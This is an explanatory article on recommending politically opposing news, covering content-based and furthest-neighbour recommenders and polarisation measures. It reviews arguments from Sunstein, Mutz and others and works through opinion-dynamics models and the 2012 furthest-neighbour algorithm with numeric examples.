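# Recommending opposing political views: counter-attitudinal and furthest-neighbour news recommendation

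## What it means to recommend the other side

Counter-attitudinal news recommendation means choosing articles because they lean against the reader's political views. Most news recommenders instead pick articles similar to those the reader has already opened, and in political news these often have similar politics too. Some researchers have proposed doing the opposite, for instance by finding the readers whose politics differ most from a given person's and recommending articles those readers have read.

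The proposal raises two questions that need different evidence. The technical question is whether a program can find an opposing article on a subject the reader cares about. The other is whether reading the article changes what the reader thinks or how they feel about the other side. A program could find such articles every time without changing any reader's views or feelings.

### How a news recommender works

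A recommender is a program that selects a few items for each user from a large pool. News is harder to recommend because articles arrive all day and go stale quickly, so a site has little time to gather clicks on any one of them. In *ZoRRO*, Kruse, Tofteskov and colleagues (2026) describe a recommender simple enough to follow by hand, which they ran on the website of the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet.

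It starts from the reading history, the articles a person has opened. A language model turns the text of each article into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 of them in one version) that stands for the article, so that pieces on similar matters get similar lists. To compare two articles, the program treats each list as an arrow and computes the cosine of the angle between them. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ZoRRO adds a second comparison, which gives 1 if the two articles belong to the same section of the paper and 0 if they do not. A candidate article's score is then

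score = e^(−λt) × (sum of its similarities to the articles in the history)

where t is the candidate's age in hours and λ sets how fast news loses value. With λ at 0.015, the best setting in the offline tests, a day-old article keeps about 70% of its weight and a two-day-old one about half. In the live trial the program scored 250 popular recent articles in this way and put the highest scorers in front of the reader.

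Larger systems learn from past clicks but have much the same structure. *NewsReX* (2025), which presents an open-source toolkit, describes the standard parts. One component makes an embedding for each article, and another condenses the reader's history into a single embedding. The program then multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the results to predict a click. Some of these systems use very little text, such as the model in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025), which uses only headlines.

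Collaborative filtering predicts a person's next article from the histories of similar users (*LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, 2025). These users are the person's nearest neighbours. Furthest-neighbour methods draw on the least similar users instead.

### How similarity narrows the politics

Researchers commonly give each article a political stance score from −2 (very liberal, or left-wing in American usage) to +2 (very conservative). *Constructing Political Coordinates* (Earl, Ding and colleagues, 2025) takes its scores from AllSides, a website that rates the lean of American news outlets, so each article gets its outlet's score, whatever the article itself argues. A reader who has opened articles scored −2, −1, −1 and 0 has an average stance of −1.

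Suppose a reader named Dana has opened two articles on gun control from outlets scored −1 and one on immigration from an outlet scored +1. Suppose also that each article's embedding has only three numbers: how much the article concerns guns, how much it concerns immigration, and which side's vocabulary it uses (−1 for phrases common in liberal outlets, such as "extreme right", and +1 for phrases common in conservative ones, such as "radical left"). Her gun articles are both (1, 0, −1), and her immigration article is (0, 1, 1). Four new, equally recent articles are now available to recommend.

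| New article | Embedding | Similarity to each gun article | Similarity to the immigration article | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns, liberal outlet | (1, 0, −1) | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Immigration, liberal outlet | (0, 1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Guns, conservative outlet | (1, 0, 1) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Immigration, conservative outlet | (0, 1, 1) | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

If the page has room for two articles, Dana gets two liberal ones, so her recommendations average −1 although her history averaged about −0.3. The conservative immigration article comes last because the vocabulary of her gun articles counts against it, even though the only immigration article she ever chose was conservative. *Reducing Cross-Topic Political Homogenization in Content-Based News Recommendation* (Shivaram, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem and gives "extreme right" as an example of a phrase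 that carries one topic's politics over to another.

Suppose Dana opens the liberal immigration article, perhaps only because it is there, and the program adds it to her history. When four more articles of the same kinds arrive the next day, both liberal ones score 2.0 and both conservative ones score 0. One click has widened the gap between the weaker liberal article and the stronger conservative one from 0.5 to 2.0, even though the program has no political rule.

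Collaborative filtering can have the same effect. The readers most like Dana are the ones who opened the same gun articles, and if most of them are liberals, most of the articles it can recommend to her from their reading are liberal too. The toy example uses a hand-picked strength for this effect. A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, none of them labelled "politics", so how much a real site narrows its readers' news has to be measured.

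### Opposing whom, and on what

Counter-attitudinal, or opposing, content leans against the reader's own views, while pro-attitudinal, or like-minded, content leans the same way they do. A liberal article on immigration is like-minded for Dana if judged by her average lean, but opposing if judged by what she has read on immigration. Earl and colleagues judge topic by topic. They use the term "pointed diversity" for recommending articles on topics the reader already follows, but with a different lean from what she has read on that topic. For Dana, this means conservative articles on guns and liberal ones on immigration.

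What people read is also an imperfect guide to what they believe, since they open some articles to disagree with them. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) asked participants directly whether they agreed or disagreed with one statement on each of eleven topics before recommending anything.

Making news more "diverse" can mean at least four different changes, and showing opposing articles is only one of them. Suppose Dana's page has ten political articles, eight from liberal outlets and two from neutral ones.

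A site can show her fewer like-minded articles. It might cut the eight liberal articles to four and fill the space with neutral reports or football stories. No conservative article has to appear. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier Facebook experiment of this type, which moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed.

A balanced mix would give her two articles at each of the five stance scores. The mix includes conservative articles but uses no information about Dana, so every reader could receive the same ten. The choice of topics can still reflect each reader's interests. One ranking method that Stray and colleagues tested inserts posts from 95 news sources of varied leanings, matched to the topics each user follows.

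Bridging content is content that people on both sides are likely to value. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) say its purpose is to increase mutual understanding and trust across divides, not to make everyone believe the same things. Ranking for bridging requires a way to measure which users are unlike each other, and *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) lists several candidates, including what people post or read and whom they follow.

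Finally, a site can choose articles because they are far from the reader, as furthest-neighbour methods do. Three imaginary articles show how this differs from bridging. Article A pleases 90% of liberal readers and 5% of conservative ones, article B pleases 60% and 55%, and article C pleases 5% and 90%. A recommender based on what people like Dana enjoy will show her A. A bridging rule will select B, which could be a good report on hospital waiting times that contains no opposing opinion. A distance-based rule will select C, the article she is least likely to enjoy.

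An experiment on one of these changes is weak evidence about the others. Average stance scores also do little to distinguish the changes, because ten neutral articles average 0, and so do five articles at −2 and five at +2. Liu and colleagues therefore also measure how evenly a list spreads over the five scores, using normalised entropy, which is 0 when every article has the same score and 1 when all five scores are equally common. An even split between −1 and +1 has a normalised entropy of 0.43.

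### Who does the narrowing

Both the program and Dana's own choices shaped her page. Her part is called selective exposure, the tendency to seek out information that confirms one's beliefs and avoid information that challenges them. It can occur between outlets, as when someone reads only one newspaper, or within a single outlet, when people of different politics pick different articles. *Audience capture, selective exposure, affective assimilation or ideological sorting?* (2026), a study of climate politics, looks for the second kind.

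The activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" to describe his worry that personalised ranking would quietly hide from people whatever they were not inclined to like. "Echo chamber" is an older and looser term. The Reuters Institute's literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, uses it for any enclosed media space that magnifies a message and shields it from rebuttal, whatever the cause, and treats a filter bubble as the kind that ranking algorithms produce. When judging recommenders, it helps to separate the terms by cause, so that a filter bubble is created by the system and an echo chamber by people's own choices and contacts, such as the channels they watch and the friends whose links they open. Usage varies widely, and *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, 2024) examines differences in definition and measurement as a reason why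 scholars disagree about whether echo chambers and filter bubbles exist.

A different ranking rule can undo narrowing that the old rule caused, but it may not help if readers cause the narrowing themselves, because they can scroll past opposing articles. In practice the two causes reinforce each other, because the recommender bases its choices on clicks that come from selective exposure. The Reuters Institute points out that data from one site cannot show that anyone sees only one side, since a person with a thoroughly partisan feed may watch a public broadcaster every evening.

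### Measuring polarisation

Ideological polarisation is the distance between people's positions on policy. If the average Democrat is at −1 on a five-point policy scale and the average Republican is at +1, the distance is 2. If each moves half a point outwards, it becomes 3. Affective polarisation is how much more people dislike the other party's supporters than their own. Either can change without the other. For example, supporters of the two parties may come to dislike each other more while their views on tax stay the same.

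Researchers usually measure feelings with the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate a group from 0 to 100 degrees. In the American National Election Studies' *2024 Household Questionnaire* (2024), ratings above 50 mean favourable and warm, ratings below 50 mean unfavourable, and 50 is for people who feel neither. To calculate affective polarisation, researchers typically subtract a respondent's rating of the opposing party from the rating of their own, so a person who rates their own party 70 and the other 20 has a score of 50 degrees. *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* (Tyler and Iyengar, 2023) puts the average gap among American partisans at 24 degrees in 1980 and 51 in 2020, though a move from face-to-face to online surveys accounts for part of the rise.

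There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) notes that a cool rating does not prove hatred, and that a question about "the Republican Party" may make people think of politicians more than ordinary Republicans. Stray and colleagues instead ask about party members, and also ask how comfortable respondents would be having friends from each party.

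That friendship question uses a scale from 1 to 7, so its results can't sensibly be added to those from a scale of 0 to 100. Both can be expressed in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's answers spread. If the thermometer gap has an SD of 30 degrees and a change to a feed lowers the average gap by 3 degrees, the effect is 0.1 SD. On a bell-shaped distribution, that would move a person from the middle to about the 46th percentile. The unit depends on the sample, so the same 3 degrees would be 0.2 SD in a group whose answers spread half as widely.

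### Three outcomes and the studies that bear on them

The outcomes at stake are engagement, satisfaction and polarisation. Engagement is what readers do. The most common measure is the click-through rate, which is 4% if readers open 4 of every 100 recommended articles. Another is time spent on the site. Satisfaction is what readers think of the service. Liu and colleagues measure it by the share of articles that people vote up and by asking them afterwards whether they enjoyed the system. Readers can be engaged but dissatisfied, for example if they click on an infuriating headline and end up annoyed with the site. Polarisation, in either sense, concerns the reader's politics and has to be measured separately.

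Different kinds of study can show different things. Mathematical models work out what would follow if people responded to opposing views in some assumed way. Simulations run a recommender on invented readers. They are an inexpensive way to test whether it can find opposing articles, but a simulated click-through rate is an average of probabilities that the researchers chose. User studies record real clicks and opinions, often over a short time; a session in the study by Liu and colleagues took about an hour. Observation of live platforms captures ordinary reading on a large scale, but it is hard to separate the effects of readers' choices from those of the recommender. To learn whether opposing news changes people's politics, researchers have to assign people at random to different articles or feeds and then ask about their political views.

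## Why opposing views might help or harm: arguments and models

### Encounters nobody chose

The best-known argument for showing people news they would not pick predates social media. In *Democracy and the Internet*, the American law professor Sunstein (2001) imagined a world in which everyone could filter their news perfectly, so that one person saw only football and another heard only from fellow conservatives. He thought such a world would lack two things a diverse democracy needs: people coming across topics and opinions they did not choose in advance, including irritating ones, and most citizens having some experiences in common.

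Sunstein took the street as his model. American law obliges governments to keep streets and parks open to speakers, so a commuter may have to walk past a protest she would rather avoid, and protesters can reach people who would never have looked for them. In Sunstein's account, newspapers and the evening news serve the same purpose for a whole country, because someone who buys the paper for one story also sees the headlines of others.

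Sunstein also feared that people who don't encounter opposing views would undergo group polarisation, in which discussing an issue with like-minded others tends to make their views more extreme. He gives two explanations. The first is that members of a group that leans against a tax, for example, know few arguments in its favour, so they mostly hear arguments against it from each other. The second is that people shift towards the dominant opinion to be well thought of. Opposing articles could supply the missing arguments, but they would do little to reduce the wish to please one's friends. Sunstein's figures on American judges, reported in Harvard Magazine's *The Internet*, suggest that being among like-minded people has a large effect even when both sides are heard. The gap between the votes of Democratic and Republican appointees was 10% on mixed panels and 30% on single-party panels, although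 every panel hears lawyers for both sides.

Schudson, in *Shaking Hands*, shared Sunstein's concern but thought it exaggerated, since people also get common experiences from everyday life. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Pointing at the Wrong Villain* objects that Sunstein idealises public debate, and notes that he concedes extremism is not always bad, using the Abolitionists as his example. Sunstein's later book *#Republic* adds the economic argument that each person will follow the news less than would be best for society, because people pass on what they know and so part of the benefit goes to others. A Richmond Fed review doubts that this matters much in practice, because one person's failure to follow the news does not stop anyone else from looking things up.

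Sunstein wanted people to see material they had not chosen and to have experiences in common. Recommending opposing articles would serve only the first aim. Dana, the reader in the earlier example, would see conservative articles she had not chosen, but her page would be as personalised as before, and her conservative neighbour would see a different one. A common front page would do more to give them shared experiences.

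### Talk across party lines

*Cross-Cutting Social Networks* (Mutz, 2002) used a national survey that asked Americans whom they talked to about politics and how far they agreed with each person. Those who heard more disagreement knew more of the reasons behind views they did not hold. They were also more tolerant, meaning more willing to uphold the civil liberties of political groups they disliked. The survey could not show whether disagreement caused tolerance, because tolerant people may keep more varied company. Mutz therefore added a laboratory experiment that controlled whether participants encountered political views they shared or rejected, and its results supported a causal effect on tolerance.

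Mutz's later work is less encouraging about opposing views as such. *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere* (Mutz, 2025) compares a survey taken just before the 1996 presidential election with a repeat before the 2020 election, which asked the same questions in the same order. The average number of people respondents discussed politics with rose from 1.66 to 2.01. Almost all of the growth was in like-minded partners, and the number of opposing partners hardly changed. Even so, tolerance fell by about 9% of its 1996 level, and the gap between the number of reasons people could give for their own side and for the other side more than doubled.

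Mutz then counted like-minded, neutral and opposing discussion partners separately. The number of opposing partners was only weakly related to a person's tolerance, but people with more like-minded partners were less tolerant. She concluded that her earlier emphasis on opposing talk had been misplaced and that the balance of the whole network matters. The 2020 study did not include an experiment, and Mutz notes that intolerant people may seek out like-minded company.

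If reading works like talking, taking a like-minded article off Dana's page could do as much good as adding an opposing one. On a page with ten slots, both can happen at once, because each opposing article takes the place of another. But reading may not work like talking. Mutz's results are mostly about friends, relatives and colleagues, since only 2% of the discussion partners in 2020 came from social media or other online sources. Dana can't question an article as she could a friend, and she has no friendship to protect when she reads one.

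Mutz also found that, in both years, people whose networks contained more disagreement were less likely to vote, even after she allowed for network size. Her explanation is that like-minded company makes people confident and enthusiastic, while disagreement makes them unsure and puts relationships at risk. A recommender that made readers more tolerant might therefore make some of them less politically active, and a newspaper would not see either change in its click figures.

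In a related argument from research on prejudice, Gordon Allport's *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) proposed that contact between groups reduces hostility when members meet as equals and work together towards shared goals, with the support of authorities. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp reviewed 515 studies in 2006 and found that contact usually goes with less prejudice even when some of these conditions are missing. A news page provides almost none of them. Dana doesn't meet or work with conservatives there, and what she reads may attack people like her. Contact research gives more support to showing her an article that lets her get to know a conservative than one that explains why conservatives are right about guns.

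### What a news recommender is for

Whether Dana should see such articles depends on what one wants from the press. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019), Natali Helberger, a law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, compares what different theories of democracy would want from a recommender. On a liberal view, it should help people pursue their own interests and respect their privacy and choices. On a participatory view, it should show citizens the news they need to play their part, whether or not they would have picked it. Deliberative theorists want people to weigh competing arguments, so the recommender should give different views comparable prominence and prefer a reasoned tone. Critical theorists want it to make room for voices that the mainstream press neglects.

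These views lead to different recommendations. Suppose Dana's state is about to vote on a gun law. A liberal recommender gives her more of the gun coverage she already follows. A participatory one shows her what the law would do and where each party stands, and a deliberative one pairs the best article for the law with the best one against it. A critical one might pick an interview with people from a neighbourhood that reporters seldom visit, whose opinions may not fit on a left-right scale. Counter-attitudinal recommendation fits the deliberative view best, but only if the opposing article is good. Under the liberal view, Dana would have to ask for opposing articles.

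### Readers who resist

Psychologists have long doubted that people weigh opposing arguments fairly. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran the classic experiment in 1979, with 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. Both groups judged the study that supported their own side to be better, and both said afterwards that they held their view more strongly.

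*Opinion dynamics with backfire effect and biased assimilation* defines biased assimilation as giving more weight to information that supports one's beliefs than to information that contradicts them. It treats backfire, in which contrary information strengthens the original belief, as the extreme form of biased assimilation. Psychologists use the broader term "motivated reasoning" for thinking steered toward the conclusion a person would like to reach.

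Discounting differs from backfire, but it can also leave a reader more extreme. If a reader at +1 on the stance scale moves 20% of the way towards a like-minded article but only 5% of the way towards an opposing one, an article at 0 moves her to 0.95, and one at +2 then moves her to 1.16. Both articles were equally far from her starting position and neither backfired, yet she ended up further out. The opposing article alone would have moved her slightly towards the centre. Biased assimilation is therefore a stronger objection to a balanced page than to one that replaces like-minded articles with opposing ones.

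One reply is that the benefits Mutz describes, knowing the other side's reasons and tolerating the people who hold them, do not require anyone to change their mind. The 1979 result also relies on the students' own reports of how their views changed, and people who have just spent an hour defending a position may overestimate how much firmer their views have become.

### Who decides

Dana did not ask for conservative articles, so an editor who shows them to her for the good of democracy is overriding her choice. Sunstein openly accepts this because he holds that a free and diverse society needs more than unrestricted individual choice, and that some unwelcome encounters are part of freedom itself. Defenders of opposing recommendations add that removing these articles would not give Dana an unfiltered page, because a program that ranks by predicted clicks also selects what she sees. This reply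 is only partly convincing, since the click-based program at least bases its selection on something she did.

Making the feature opt-in would remove most of the objection, but it would probably also lose most of the audience. Mutz reports that a large majority of Americans say they want to avoid difficult conversations across party lines, and she infers that most such conversations happen by accident. An opt-in feature would mainly reach people who already enjoy arguing. Compromises include turning the feature on by default with a visible way to turn it off, or adjusting the amount of opposing news for each reader. Reiter-Haas and Lex (2025), in *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI*, note that the level of diversity people accept varies from user to user, and warn that the most diverse list is usually not the best one.

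Someone must also decide what counts as opposing. Scoring whole outlets misclassifies a liberal columnist at a conservative paper, and a scale built for American parties fits other countries badly. Even with perfect scores, a rule that maximises distance will always pick an article at +2 over one at +0.8, so Dana would learn about conservatives from their fringe. A site could instead show her what conservatives read most, or limit how far an article can be from her own position. Either choice is political, and the site should be prepared to publish its rule.

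### False balance

Some disagreements are about values and others are about facts, and a stance score does not separate them. Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) examined climate coverage in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the sampled articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that natural variation explains it, though by then scientists largely agreed on the human contribution. A recommender that follows each article on vaccine safety with one from the other side would create the same false balance.

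The usual reply is to recommend opposing articles only from publishers rated reliable. This handles the worst cases, but it gives more power to whoever rates reliability. If the ratings exclude more outlets on one side than on the other, readers on one side will get fewer opposing articles or will keep getting them from the same few papers. Restricting the feature to policy questions, such as what to do about emissions, avoids some of these problems. But many articles mix policy arguments with factual claims. A conservative piece on gun control, for example, may combine a fair argument about rights with a false claim about crime.

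### Bridging instead of opposing

Jonathan Stray argued in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (2021) that exposing people to diverse opinions can worsen polarisation under some conditions, and that selecting for civility as well as diversity may work better. He wanted to make conflict more constructive, not to remove disagreement. Ovadya and Thorburn's bridging proposal moves further from the original idea of recommending opposing views, because it doesn't require content to come from the other side.

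A simple bridging rule multiplies an article's approval rate among liberals by its approval rate among conservatives. Of the three imaginary articles in the previous section, the one that 60% of liberals and 55% of conservatives like scores 0.33. The two partisan ones, with 90% approval on one side and 5% on the other, score 0.045 each. A conservative article on gun rights that 80% of conservatives and 35% of liberals like would score 0.28, far above the other partisan articles, and would still give liberals an opposing argument. A site could combine the two proposals by using bridging scores to choose opposing articles for Dana.

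Bridging uses readers' reactions to screen out insults, which selecting articles by distance alone cannot do. But approval from both sides is a poor test of whether something needs to be said. Sunstein's Abolitionists, for example, would probably have scored badly in the America of 1850. Bridging may also favour stories on which nobody disagrees, leaving readers no better informed about the other side's reasons. Experiments on live feeds have begun to test such rankings.

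### A rule for how opinions move

Both sides of this argument make assumptions about how a reader responds to an article depending on how far its views are from her own. Models of opinion change express these assumptions mathematically. In one common type, a reader moves towards views near her own, ignores more distant ones, and moves away from very distant ones.

Let x be the reader's position and y the article's, both on the scale from −2 to +2. Suppose the step size is 0.2, attraction works up to a distance of 1.5, and repulsion begins beyond 2.5. Then:

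- if the distance is 1.5 or less, new x = x + 0.2 × (y − x);
- if it is between 1.5 and 2.5, x stays the same;
- if it is more than 2.5, new x = x − 0.2 × (y − x), up to the end of the scale.

Suppose a moderately conservative reader starts at +1. An article at 0 is 1 away, so she moves 0.2 towards it, to 0.8. An article at −0.8 is 1.8 away and has no effect. An article at −2 is 3 away, so she moves 0.6 in the opposite direction, to 1.6. A second article at −2 would then push her to the conservative end of the scale.

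The order of articles also matters. Two articles at 0 bring her to 0.64. The article at −0.8, which she would have ignored at the start, is now only 1.44 away and moves her to about 0.35. From there, even the article at −2 no longer repels her. Under this rule, a recommender that starts with articles close to the reader's position and gradually moves further away can bring her to positions she would not reach if it started with distant ones.

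Attraction grows with distance up to the edge of the attraction zone, so the most effective single article lies exactly at that edge, at −0.5. This position depends entirely on the thresholds, which vary widely between published models. The model in *Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes* (Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest, 2021) has no zone of indifference, so repulsion starts where attraction ends. The model in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (Araújo, 2026) has all three zones, but its attraction zone is narrow. The table rescales both models' standard thresholds to the −2 to +2 scale and keeps the step at 0.2.

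| Thresholds | Attraction up to | Repulsion from | After article at 0 | After article at −0.8 | After article at −2 | Most effective article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.60 | −0.5 |
| Axelrod and colleagues | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.36 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Araújo | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.60 | about +0.4 |
| Attraction only | any distance | never | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.40 | −2 |

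A furthest-neighbour recommender would tend to choose the article at −2, which is the best available choice in the last row and the worst in the other three. With Araújo's thresholds, the most effective article still leans conservative, so it would hardly count as opposing.

### From one reader to a population

Because people also influence each other, small differences in the thresholds can change the outcome for everyone. Axelrod and colleagues simulated 100 people on a scale from 0 to 1, most of whom started near the middle. Two people at distance d interact with probability (1/2)^(d/E), where E is exposure to other views. If d is within the tolerance T, one moves a quarter of the way towards the other. Otherwise, that person moves the same distance away. They based the repulsion on Bail and colleagues' Twitter experiment, in which Republicans who followed a liberal account became more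 conservative.

With the tolerance T at 0.25, about 80 moderates first gathered in the centre, with about 10 extremists on each side. The extremists then pushed moderates out of the centre until, after the equivalent of about 70 years, half the population was at each end. With T at 0.35, about 90 moderates gathered in the centre and stayed there. The two tolerances differ by 0.4 points on the stance scale, which runs from −2 to +2.

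Exposure mattered most at intermediate tolerances. With T at 0.3, the moderate majority survived when E was 0.1 or lower, but the population polarised quickly when E was 0.15 or higher. Higher exposure has this effect because it increases contact proportionally more between distant people than between close ones, so a larger share of all contact is between people who repel each other. Under the formula, raising E from 0.1 to 0.3 lifts the chance of interaction from 50% to 79% for people 0.1 apart, and from under 2% to 25%, about a sixteenfold increase, for people 0.6 apart. When T was 0.5 or more, the population converged at all but the lowest levels of exposure.

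Axelrod and colleagues accordingly list strict limits on exposure to dissimilar views among the ways to avoid rapid polarisation, and they mention the conflict over school desegregation in 1970s Boston as a case where contact may have deepened hostility. But tolerance is fixed in their model, so contact cannot raise it. Allport hypothesised that the right kind of contact does raise tolerance, so the model assumes an answer to the question on which supporters and critics of exposure disagree. The model also showed that final polarisation fell by about half if people were drawn back towards their starting position just 1% of the time, for instance by their economic interests. Most readers have reasons for their politics that do not come from the news, and a model that omits them will exaggerate the effect of any news feed.

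Araújo's model, from August 2026, includes a recommender. Its 200 simulated people divide their attention between others nearby and a feed with ten slots. A neutral feed selects sources regardless of opinion, a similarity feed favours like-minded sources, and a controversy feed favours sources at a particular distance. When influence can only pull opinions closer together, a neutral feed that receives 20% to 30% of people's attention reduces about seven clusters of opinion to between three and four, whereas the similarity feed keeps groups apart.

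Adding repulsion reversed the ranking. On a measure of polarisation with a maximum of 1, the neutral feed reached 0.98, the controversy feed 0.89 and the similarity feed 0.66. By then the population had split into two camps, at −y and +y on a scale from −1 to +1, and Araújo derives a formula for how fast they separate:

speed = 2 × λ × η × p × y

Here λ is the share of attention that goes to the feed, η is the strength of repulsion (0.4) and p is the share of slots filled from the other camp. The neutral feed has p = 0.5. For the similarity feed, p is 0.008 when the camps stand at ±0.6, so the camps still separate, but about 60 times more slowly than with the neutral feed. Araújo did not simulate a furthest-neighbour feed. By the same formula, one that filled every slot from the other camp would have p = 1 and drive the camps apart twice as fast as the neutral feed.

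Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, modelled programs that suggest new contacts. Suggesting people with many shared contacts made networks prone to polarisation, even though nobody in the model was trying to avoid disagreement. When contact with the other group moved some people towards its views and others away from them, linking people with few shared contacts moderated opinions. This is encouraging for furthest-neighbour methods, although two people who share no contacts may still share their politics.

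Santos has since worked with other researchers on programs that match people by both shared contacts and shared opinions. In the model in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026), disagreement never pushes opinions further apart, yet strong matching by opinion still splits the population into camps with no links between them. Giving a little weight to shared contacts keeps the network connected and favours moderate views. The model also suggests that removing polarisation is not enough of a goal. When matching is weak, everyone ends up agreeing, so polarisation is zero by the paper's measure, but the opinion they agree on is as likely to be extreme on one side as on the other.

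Most of these models track opinions, so they concern ideological polarisation. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* models affective polarisation. In one of its cases, two parties of about equal size reach consensus if people see a representative sample of everyone, but may polarise if people see the other party more often than their own. Showing readers mostly opposing articles would create that imbalance.

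### What a model cannot establish

The thresholds in these models do not come from measurements of newspaper readers. Araújo states that no parameter in his model comes from data and that repulsion itself is contested. He cites laboratory experiments that found little sign of people moving away from views they dislike. The evidence he cites for repulsion concerns teenagers' taste in clothes and comes from a study that followed social networks over time.

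A realistic outcome does not show that a model has the right mechanism. *Differentiation without Distancing* describes a population that splits into two camps without repulsion, because people mostly hear arguments from others like themselves. More opposing arguments should help in that model but can do harm in Axelrod and colleagues' model, even though both can end with the same two camps. According to *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, Mäs and Bischofberger found that whether personalisation polarises depends largely on the assumed model of opinion change.

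The models also leave out much of what happens on a news site. Most assume that an article on the page affects the reader whether or not she opens it. The models represent an article's position but not its quality or tone, so a calm report at −1 has the same effect as an insulting one. *Consensus or conflict*, a review of research on recommenders and polarisation, finds the evidence strongest on what recommenders show people and weaker on how this affects their attitudes.

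Models can still help experimenters decide what to measure. If there are zones of attraction and repulsion, the same opposing article should draw some readers closer and push others away, and the average effect could be near zero even though both groups move. Araújo suggests measuring beforehand how far from their own view participants still consider an opinion acceptable, and then testing whether the effect of opposing news depends on that distance.

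## Furthest neighbours computed from ratings

A furthest-neighbour recommender must identify a reader's opposites. The method began with films and had no political aim. *Increasing Diversity Through Furthest Neighbor-Based Recommendation* (Said, Kille and colleagues, 2012) addressed a weakness of ordinary collaborative filtering. People with similar tastes have often seen the same films, so a program that relies on a viewer's nearest neighbours tends to recommend films she already knows. The team, from the Technical University of Berlin, wanted a second program to find different films, and based it on the proverb "The enemy of my enemy is my friend".

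### How the algorithm works

The program compares the target user with everyone who has rated at least five of the same items. It ignores middling ratings, such as three stars out of five. Otherwise, two people who disagree about every controversial film might look alike because they both gave three stars to many forgettable ones.

Next it calculates how similar each pair's remaining ratings are. One measure is Pearson's correlation:

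r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²)

Here a and b are the two people's ratings of the same item, and ā and b̄ are their average ratings. The result is 1 if their ratings rise and fall together in proportion and −1 if they move in exactly opposite directions.

Suppose a news site lets readers give articles one to five stars. Dana gives five articles on gun control 5, 5, 4, 1 and 2 stars, and Carl gives the same articles 1, 2, 1, 5 and 4. Their correlation is −0.92, so Carl is a good candidate for one of Dana's furthest neighbours. Said and colleagues also used the cosine, which is 0.55 for these raw ratings. A cosine can't fall below 0 when every rating is positive, so 0.55 isn't a sign of moderate agreement here. Carl is a candidate on this measure because his score is low compared with other readers' scores.

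Finally, the program takes the users with the lowest similarity and recommends the items they like least.

Users with opposite tastes may be hard to find. In the three datasets used by Isufi, Pocchiari and Hanjalic (2021), in *Accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommender systems via graph convolutions*, correlations ranged from −0.2 to 1.0. With negative correlations that weak, the furthest neighbours are mostly people whose tastes are largely unrelated to the user's, so their dislikes don't reliably predict what she will enjoy.

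### Opposites' dislikes and opposites' favourites

The 2012 rule is meant to find things a person will like, so it recommends what her opposites dislike. Political furthest-neighbour methods instead recommend what her opposites like. Earl and colleagues cite the 2012 paper as an early attempt to make recommendations more diverse, but their own method recommends the articles rated highest by a reader's opposites and by people similar to those opposites.

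The table shows how the two rules would rank four articles that Carl has rated and Dana hasn't read. The program doesn't have access to the ratings in the third column.

| Article | Carl's rating | Rating Dana would give | Rank by opposites' dislikes | Rank by opposites' favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for a stricter gun law | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| The case against the same law | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
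| A report on hospital waiting times | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| A garbled report on a council meeting | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If there is room for only one article, the dislikes rule recommends the case for the law Dana already supports, and the favourites rule recommends the case against it. The 2012 rule could therefore narrow her reading when used on political news, just as a nearest-neighbour recommender does, even though it draws on a completely different set of readers.

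Each rule makes a different mistake when it adds a second article. The dislikes rule adds the garbled report, because Carl's low rating doesn't show whether he objected to its politics or its writing. The favourites rule adds the hospital report, which Dana would probably enjoy but doesn't oppose anything she believes. Both rules work best when ratings mostly reflect what divides people. When ratings mostly reflect quality, the dislikes rule will recommend bad articles and the favourites rule popular ones.

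### The film test

Said and colleagues tested their rule on ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation website. They removed the 100 most popular films because these made people with very different tastes look similar. About a quarter of all users had given top marks to the three most popular films. They also removed users with fewer than 40 ratings. Their random sample contained 1 million ratings of 9,432 films by 44,214 users.

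The team hid some of the films that each user had rated above their own average, then measured precision, the share of recommended films that were among the hidden ones. The furthest-neighbour lists were 20% to 60% as precise as the nearest-neighbour lists, depending on list length and the similarity measure.

The nearest-neighbour program's accuracy was already very low. For lists of ten films with Pearson's correlation, it scored 0.011, or about one hit in 90 recommendations. The furthest-neighbour program scored 21% of that, or about one hit in 430. Said and colleagues still call this loss tolerable.

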